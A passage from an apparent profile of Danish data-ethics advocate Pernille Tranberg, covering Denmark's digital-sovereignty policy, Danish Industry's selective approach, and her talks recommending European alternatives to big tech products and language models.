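Tranberg was least satisfied with the fourth. She had tried to include a social network on a Danish server that uses ActivityPub, an open standard that lets separately run networks exchange posts. Someone with an account on a Danish server can follow someone on a German one, much as people can email each other across providers. Whoever runs the server sets its rules and doesn't need to rank posts to benefit advertisers. She also wanted to require state-supported media, including the public broadcaster DR, to take the lead with a platform for discussing politics and society away from big tech's algorithms. Only a suggestion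 to consider making media support more "platform- and technology-neutral" remained.

The two ideas work better together. Nettby and Arto, the Nordic networks that had closed, had to persuade people to leave their friends behind. A server using ActivityPub is connected to other such servers from the start, but most Danes' friends aren't on those either. A broadcaster with a large audience might bring some of them over. The objection is that politicians would be telling news organisations where to publish. Those organisations would also have to moderate what the public wrote, which is expensive and rarely popular. Unsurprisingly, the group of 11, which included a broadcaster, settled for something vaguer.

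The report suggested that the government could appoint three municipalities to pilot alternatives to big tech's products, with money and professional support, and that schools in three municipalities could do the same. Tranberg added that the municipal pilots would need "an order from above" because, in her experience, KL, the association of Danish municipalities, would not start them by itself.

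The ministers at the launch were friendly but committed to little. Caroline Stage, the digital minister, said Denmark had taken the first step by acknowledging its dependence, and that escaping it would take time. Bødskov thanked the group for setting a direction that could keep Danes from becoming slaves to the tech giants.

### What happened to the pilots and the council

Digital sovereignty has since become official policy, as one of four focus areas in *Den fællesoffentlige digitaliseringsstrategi 2026-2029*, the joint strategy of the government, KL and the association of Danish regions. It is also part of the main theme of *Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling 2026* (2026), the annual statement of the digital ministry (Digitaliseringsministeriet), along with children's safety online. The expert group had covered both subjects, but the ministry linked them to the EU presidency and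 an increasingly uncertain world.

The partners in the joint strategy commissioned a study of what authorities had learned from moving to other technologies. PA Consulting's *Digital suverænitet i den offentlige sektor* (2026), finished in January, draws on more than 30 interviews and 15 cases. It refers to public-sector pilots that the partners intend to carry out. The pilots were therefore still at the planning stage a little over a year after the expert group's last report, and the strategy does not appear to have adopted the model of three appointed municipalities.

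There is even less sign of the council. Neither PA Consulting's summary nor the Agency for Digital Government's outline of its sovereignty work mentions one. The consultants instead did part of the job the expert group had intended for the council, gathering an overview and giving advice.

Some municipalities had acted without an order. Aarhus switched its cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to a European supplier, and Copenhagen analysed its risks and its ties to suppliers. This is slight evidence against Tranberg's view that pilots must come from above, but these are Denmark's two largest municipalities and have resources that small ones lack.

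*Her er danske kommuners favorittalternativer til big tech* (2026), from the Norwegian site Digi.no, reported that Danish municipalities had tested at least 59 alternatives to big tech that were European or open-source (software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change). The German collaboration software Nextcloud was among the popular ones. Two weeks later, Digi.no's *Splitter nytt Microsoft-alternativ på vei til danske kommuner* (2026) reported plans to offer some, but not all, of the municipalities an open-source alternative to Microsoft Office.

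Then in November, Olifent (2026) reported in *Tok første skritt mot Microsoft-uavhengighet* that a project seen as Denmark's first step towards independence from Microsoft had ended without a proper evaluation. The pilots that the expert group proposed were meant for sharing experience, and other authorities can learn little from a trial that nobody evaluates.

Funding is also a problem. The 2026 Finance Act set aside 80 million kroner over four years for an action plan on digital sovereignty, or about 20 million a year. According to PA Consulting, the municipalities paid 538 million kroner for Microsoft licences in 2023, and the state paid more than half a billion in 2024. The annual budget for reducing digital dependence is therefore about 2% of what the public sector pays Microsoft.

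### The case for being selective

PA Consulting's findings give some support to both sides of the argument over how far Denmark should go. Real European alternatives exist for software and cloud services, as Tranberg maintains, but there are far fewer for computers, servers and network equipment. The authorities in the study thought full sovereignty was unrealistic, so they did not aim for it. They also did not expect to save much money, since changing systems takes investment and retraining. The consultants define greater sovereignty as more control and fewer ties to suppliers, including Danish and European ones, since a municipality can be just as dependent on a local company that owns the code.

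Tranberg's commentary also points to a weakness in the expert group's suggestion that the EU could require data localisation, meaning that data on digital infrastructure stays within its borders. An American law, the CLOUD Act, can compel American suppliers to hand over data even when they store it in the EU, so who controls the supplier matters more than where the server is.

Dansk Industri (Danish Industry), Denmark's main business organisation, made the fullest case for a selective approach in February 2026. Its paper *Vejen til styrket digital suverænitet* attributes Europe's dependence largely to falling competitiveness. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital infrastructure, and the organisation argues that avoiding foreign products won't change that while European companies lack capital and skilled people. It also argues that Denmark can't change this alone, and so should build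 on European standards and solutions and stay open to international cooperation.

Danish Industry wants the government to prioritise and names five critical technologies, among them AI, quantum technology and advanced semiconductors. It asks for at least a billion kroner extra a year for research in such fields. For public systems, it proposes common requirements for how easily authorities can move their data and software elsewhere. An authority could then keep an American product as long as it could switch to another. Danish Industry also suggests splitting systems into smaller parts that can be replaced one at a time, starting with three to five components. It disagrees with Tranberg on other points, but both want more spending, and it calls the 80 million kroner far from enough.

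The organisation has an interest in this argument because its members would benefit from public money for technology and lighter regulation. The argument is still good when the worry is that a hospital or a payment system might stop working. A country with limited money should secure those before it replaces word processors, and a tested exit plan may protect a hospital better than a hurried change of supplier.

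It works less well for the fourth and sixth principles. A risk assessment would probably rank classroom laptops and politicians' Facebook pages near the bottom, because nothing vital fails if they go down. Tranberg cares about them because she wants children to grow up knowing that Google's and Microsoft's tools have alternatives that don't "stalk them", and she wants people to be able to follow a political debate without handing over their data.

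## Her present work and her views on AI

After the expert group finished in December 2024, Tranberg continued to speak and advise on the subjects it had covered. In September 2026 DataEthics.eu still listed her as co-founder and Advocacy and Communications Director. She also works independently as a speaker and adviser. In 2025 MyData, an organisation that promotes people's control over their own data, listed her subjects as data democracy, data and AI ethics, and digital self-defence. Her audiences range from schoolchildren and teachers to politicians, NGOs and multinationals. The profile *Pernille Tranberg* from MyData's 2023 conference has nearly the same wording but mentions data ethics without AI ethics, so AI ethics seems to be a recent addition to the way she presents herself.

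The undated PublicSpaces profile *Pernille Tranberg* lists her other posts. It evidently comes from her time on the expert group, between 2022 and 2024. At that time she sat unpaid on the advisory board of the Data for Good Foundation, on the national advisory board of the Danish Data Science Academy, and on the ethics board of Communicity, an EU-funded project. She taught pupils and teachers to understand data, and worked on research ethics. She also wrote two columns a month on digital media for Politiken, her old newspaper, and one a quarter on technology for Prosabladet, the magazine of the IT workers' union Prosa.

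The 2025 MyData profile includes none of these activities except her work with schools, but it is only a few lines long. The seats and columns may have continued into 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Communicity is the most likely to have ended, because EU projects run for a fixed term.

### Why she wants many language models

On 3 April 2024 Tranberg spoke at a conference held by Lex, Denmark's national encyclopedia, which is written by researchers and free to read online. She discussed why the world needs many language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lex's editors wrote the account of her talk in *Sådan styrer techgiganterne og kunstig intelligens din adgang til viden på nettet* (2024) ("How the tech giants and AI control your access to knowledge online"), so the wording may not be hers.

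She argued that Microsoft, Google and Meta can afford to give new software services away, and that they bring in paywalls and higher prices once people depend on them. She compared this to a heroin dealer whose first fix is free, and gave the Danish municipalities' dependence on Microsoft as an example. She expected the same to happen with AI, with the established companies buying the newcomers or forming "partnerships" with them, which she called immune to competition law. That is an overstatement, because competition law also covers agreements between companies and abuse of a dominant position. But a large company that invests in a smaller one without taking control of it can avoid the merger review that a takeover would bring.

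In its recommendations on big tech's soft power, DataEthics.eu warned Denmark not to repeat with AI the mistakes of the past decade, when it was slow to regulate social media and enforce the rules.

Tranberg also raised copyright. The New York Times had objected to AI developers' use of its articles, and she asked whether it is ethical for users to rely on a product built from other people's data. She was also concerned about fraud, the protection of children, bias, and chatbots that companies present as if they were people, which can give users a false sense of trust.

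Language is a further problem for a small country. Danish makes up so little of the text that models learn from, she argued, that anything distinctively Danish gets lost. Lex, which had been testing existing models since March 2023, saw this when it asked what people in Copenhagen live off and the answer included Italian cooking. The Danish phrase, like the English one, can refer to either food or income. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the argument now depends more on who controls the models than on whether they can handle Danish.

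She wanted Danish alternatives, but also complained that Europe starts countless small national projects, which the American companies then outcompete. She wanted European countries to work together instead. Her example of a decent platform was Aula, the intranet of Danish schools, which has no advertising, profiling or manipulative design, and which she said Danes love to hate. Aula is a slightly awkward model for a competitor to ChatGPT, though, because parents have to use it if their child's school does.

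### The 2025 talk and Europe's lost companies

Tranberg returned to Lex's conference on 23 April 2025 with a talk called "AI-etik: Alternativer til Big Tech" ("AI ethics: alternatives to big tech"). Flyverbom and the digital minister, Caroline Stage, also spoke. The editors again wrote the summaries in Lex's *Troværdig viden i en AI-tidsalder* (2025) ("Trustworthy knowledge in an age of AI"). Lex had an interest in the subject, since it used the conference to present a Danish chatbot it was building with 16 million kroner from two foundations.

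Despite its title, the talk as Lex summarised it was mostly about search engines, browsers and office software. Tranberg began with the period around 2000, when small technology companies were appearing across Europe. American companies later bought many of them or drove them out of the market. Denmark had Netminers, which supplied statistics on website visitors. Google bought Urchin, the largest company in that business, and launched Google Analytics, which soon dominated. The Danish Business Authority, Tranberg's former employer, helped promote it.

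Germany had the browser Cliqz (Lex spells it "Klix"), which closed in 2020 even though it had many users. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had said she was one of them. Tranberg's Norwegian example was again Nettby, a social network owned by the media group Schibsted. According to Lex's summary, it was banned after teachers complained that pupils spent too much time there. Her 2016 article with Hasselbalch mentions only that schools blocked it.

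She then argued that legislation against the tech giants is important but not enough. The EU had ordered Google to promote alternatives when people chose a browser. Google did this so badly, she said, that it was almost impossible to choose anything but Google, and many alternatives failed as a result. She concluded that users have to change their habits.

The example supports stricter rules at least as well. If Google made it nearly impossible to choose a competitor, a regulator that had designed the choice screen itself might have helped people who wanted to switch. Cliqz is also weak evidence for the power of users, because it had plenty of them and closed anyway. Netminers fits her conclusion better, because more website owners could have stayed with the Danish product instead of choosing Google's free one, though presumably they would have had to pay.

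Her weaker claim, that law alone isn't enough, is still right. Even a perfect choice screen does nothing if everyone picks the name they know. Near the end of the talk she also gave governments a bigger role than her conclusion suggests, citing France as evidence that political will is decisive. She accepted that public institutions find it hard to switch quickly, and repeated the idea of pilots in three municipalities or schools.

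### The alternatives she recommends

Lex's summary lists the services she suggested, in most cases with the product she wanted people to leave:

| Purpose | Her suggestion | In place of |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Ecosia (Germany) | – |
| Browser | Vivaldi (Norway) | – |
| Maps | HERE WeGo (Netherlands) | Google Maps |
| Translation | DeepL (Germany) | ChatGPT |
| Email and cloud storage | Proton (Switzerland) | Gmail, Google Docs |
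| Messages | Signal | Messenger |
| Generative AI | Mistral (France) | – |
| Website statistics | Matomo | Google Analytics |
| Shared documents at work | Nextcloud (Germany) | Google Docs |
| Cloud hosting | Scaleway (France), Hetzner (Germany) | – |

The summary misnames the map service as "WeGoHere" and gives a wrong web address for Mistral's chatbot. That chatbot was then called Le Chat, but Proton, which has a competing one, now lists it as Mistral Vibe. The summary also wrongly says Ecosia promises to plant a tree for every search, when the company plants trees with its profits.

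Each swap changes who receives the data. A shop that uses Google Analytics sends details of its visitors to Google, but with Matomo it can keep them on its own server. Encryption hides the content of a message, but a messaging company may still keep the metadata, meaning who wrote to whom and when. Tranberg recommends Signal because it doesn't store this. Signal belongs to a non-profit foundation in California, so she evidently doesn't judge a company only by where it is based, and how it treats data can matter more.

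Mistral is the only generative AI entry on the list. She suggested it but acknowledged that the company, like its competitors, had trained its models on copyrighted material.

### Whether the European products are any better

One objection to such a list is that the European services are worse than the American ones, or no more ethical. Tranberg's concession about Mistral partly answers this, but it is hard to reconcile with her talk the year before, in which she asked whether people should use products built on other people's data at all. Lex's summary doesn't explain how she got from that question to a recommendation. She may have thought dependence on American companies was the greater harm, or she may have known of no capable model without the problem.

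The European Open Source AI Index, which rates AI models on their openness, is more critical of Mistral. When the company released its Mistral 3 models, the index accepted that they filled a gap for strong European models and helped with local control of data. But Mistral had published only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. It kept the training data secret, and the index argues that outsiders need that data to properly test the model's performance and whether it complies with the law. The index calls this "open-washing" and says it takes attention away from smaller projects that are more open.

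The two complaints have different consequences for a Danish municipality. It could download the weights and run the model on a server in Denmark, so caseworkers' questions never left the building. That would address most of Tranberg's worries about surveillance. It would also address some of her worries about dependence, because Mistral couldn't switch off or change the price of the municipality's copy, but it wouldn't help the writers whose work Mistral had used.

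The index also describes Microsoft as Mistral's partner. Tranberg warned in 2024 that big tech would absorb new AI companies through this kind of arrangement, so Mistral is at best a partial escape from big tech. A few months after her talk, Swiss researchers released Apertus, a more open alternative.

Apertus is among the chatbots in *Six Charming European Chatbots* (2026), a DataEthics.eu post by Astrid Haug. Haug concedes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity are best if only complexity and speed count, and that a developer or day trader may gain nothing by switching. She puts Le Chat and Proton's Lumo ahead on privacy, compliance with EU law and digital sovereignty, and thinks the European products are "quite excellent" for most people. She bases this assessment on her own experience and gives no test results. More people are also likely to need the strongest models as they give AI longer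 and harder tasks. Haug warns that Ecosia's chatbot depends on partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI, and advises choosing it for its work on the climate.

These are Haug's views, and Tranberg's own reply on quality is much shorter. She called DeepL very effective as well as free, so she evidently doesn't think every switch requires a sacrifice. Her comparison with the heroin dealer also implies that dependence starts with an attractive offer. That may be a good reason for a government to pay more or accept a slower product. It is less likely to persuade someone with a deadline, and Tranberg herself said in 2017 that people act on their worries about data when it is easy.

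### Open source and digital independence

Tranberg's only known signed post on DataEthics.eu from 2025 or 2026 is *Public Lecture* (2025), a short announcement from 18 November. It invited people to a lecture in Aarhus on 5 December about why open source matters for democracy. The speakers were Tranberg; Renée Ridgway, a researcher at Aarhus University; and Rasmus Frey, who heads the secretariat of OS2, an association that helps public authorities with open-source software. In the post, Tranberg writes that Denmark's dependence on American big tech challenges the European values of transparency, equality and autonomy, and that open source can help, especially in schools and municipalities.

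The announcement is too short to explain how, but the usual reasoning is that if the code is public, an authority can have someone check what the software does with pupils' data and can hire another company to maintain the software if the first raises its price. The authority still needs staff who can run the software or manage the company that does.

Other posts on the site cover the same subject but don't carry her name. DataEthics.eu's *Finland Wins On Digital Sovereignty In New Index* (2025) reports that Denmark scored well below the EU average in an index from Nextcloud, one of the companies Tranberg recommends. The post warns readers that Nextcloud has a financial interest in the subject. The index counts how many copies of about 50 programs people and organisations run on their own servers, relative to population. This gives a rough picture of habits but can't show whether a Danish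 hospital could keep working without Microsoft.

### "No to singularity"

Her most sweeping statements about technology are older. In slides for IDA, the Danish engineers' union, Tranberg says "No to singularity" and no to companies that are not "human-friendly". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving themselves, and in some versions people merge with them. The slides are undated but probably come from between 2019 and 2021, because they show the television series *Years and Years*, which came out in 2019, and credit it to HBO Nordic, a streaming service that closed in 2021.

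Most of the slides are about merging people with machines. Tranberg treats implanted chips as a form of transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. She calls the chips useless, insecure and "definitely not cool". A phone or a card would do the same job. She also shows Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and refers to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's picture of superhumans alongside a global "useless class" of people without work.

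In response, she lists tasks for governments, companies and individuals. Governments should enforce data protection and competition law, buy ethical products themselves, and "set the limits of where we want to go as a society". Companies should give users control over their data, and she tells them that "it is ethical to employ humans". Individuals should learn digital self-defence and feel free to refuse new technology, which doesn't make them boring or afraid of the future. The line about employment is her clearest statement on AI and work, but it is a slogan, and the slides don't cover what a company should do when a competitor replaces its staff with software and cuts its prices.

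"No to singularity" likewise shows that she doesn't want such a future, but not whether she thinks it is possible or what she thinks would happen if it came.

The AI questions she addresses are about data and copyright, the power of a few companies, Denmark's dependence on them, children, and work. The IDA slides, Lex's summaries of her two talks and her signed 2025 post contain no statement on catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control. They also don't mention alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Her opinion on both subjects is unknown, because Lex's editors cut each talk to a page or two and she may have written about either subject in her newspaper columns.
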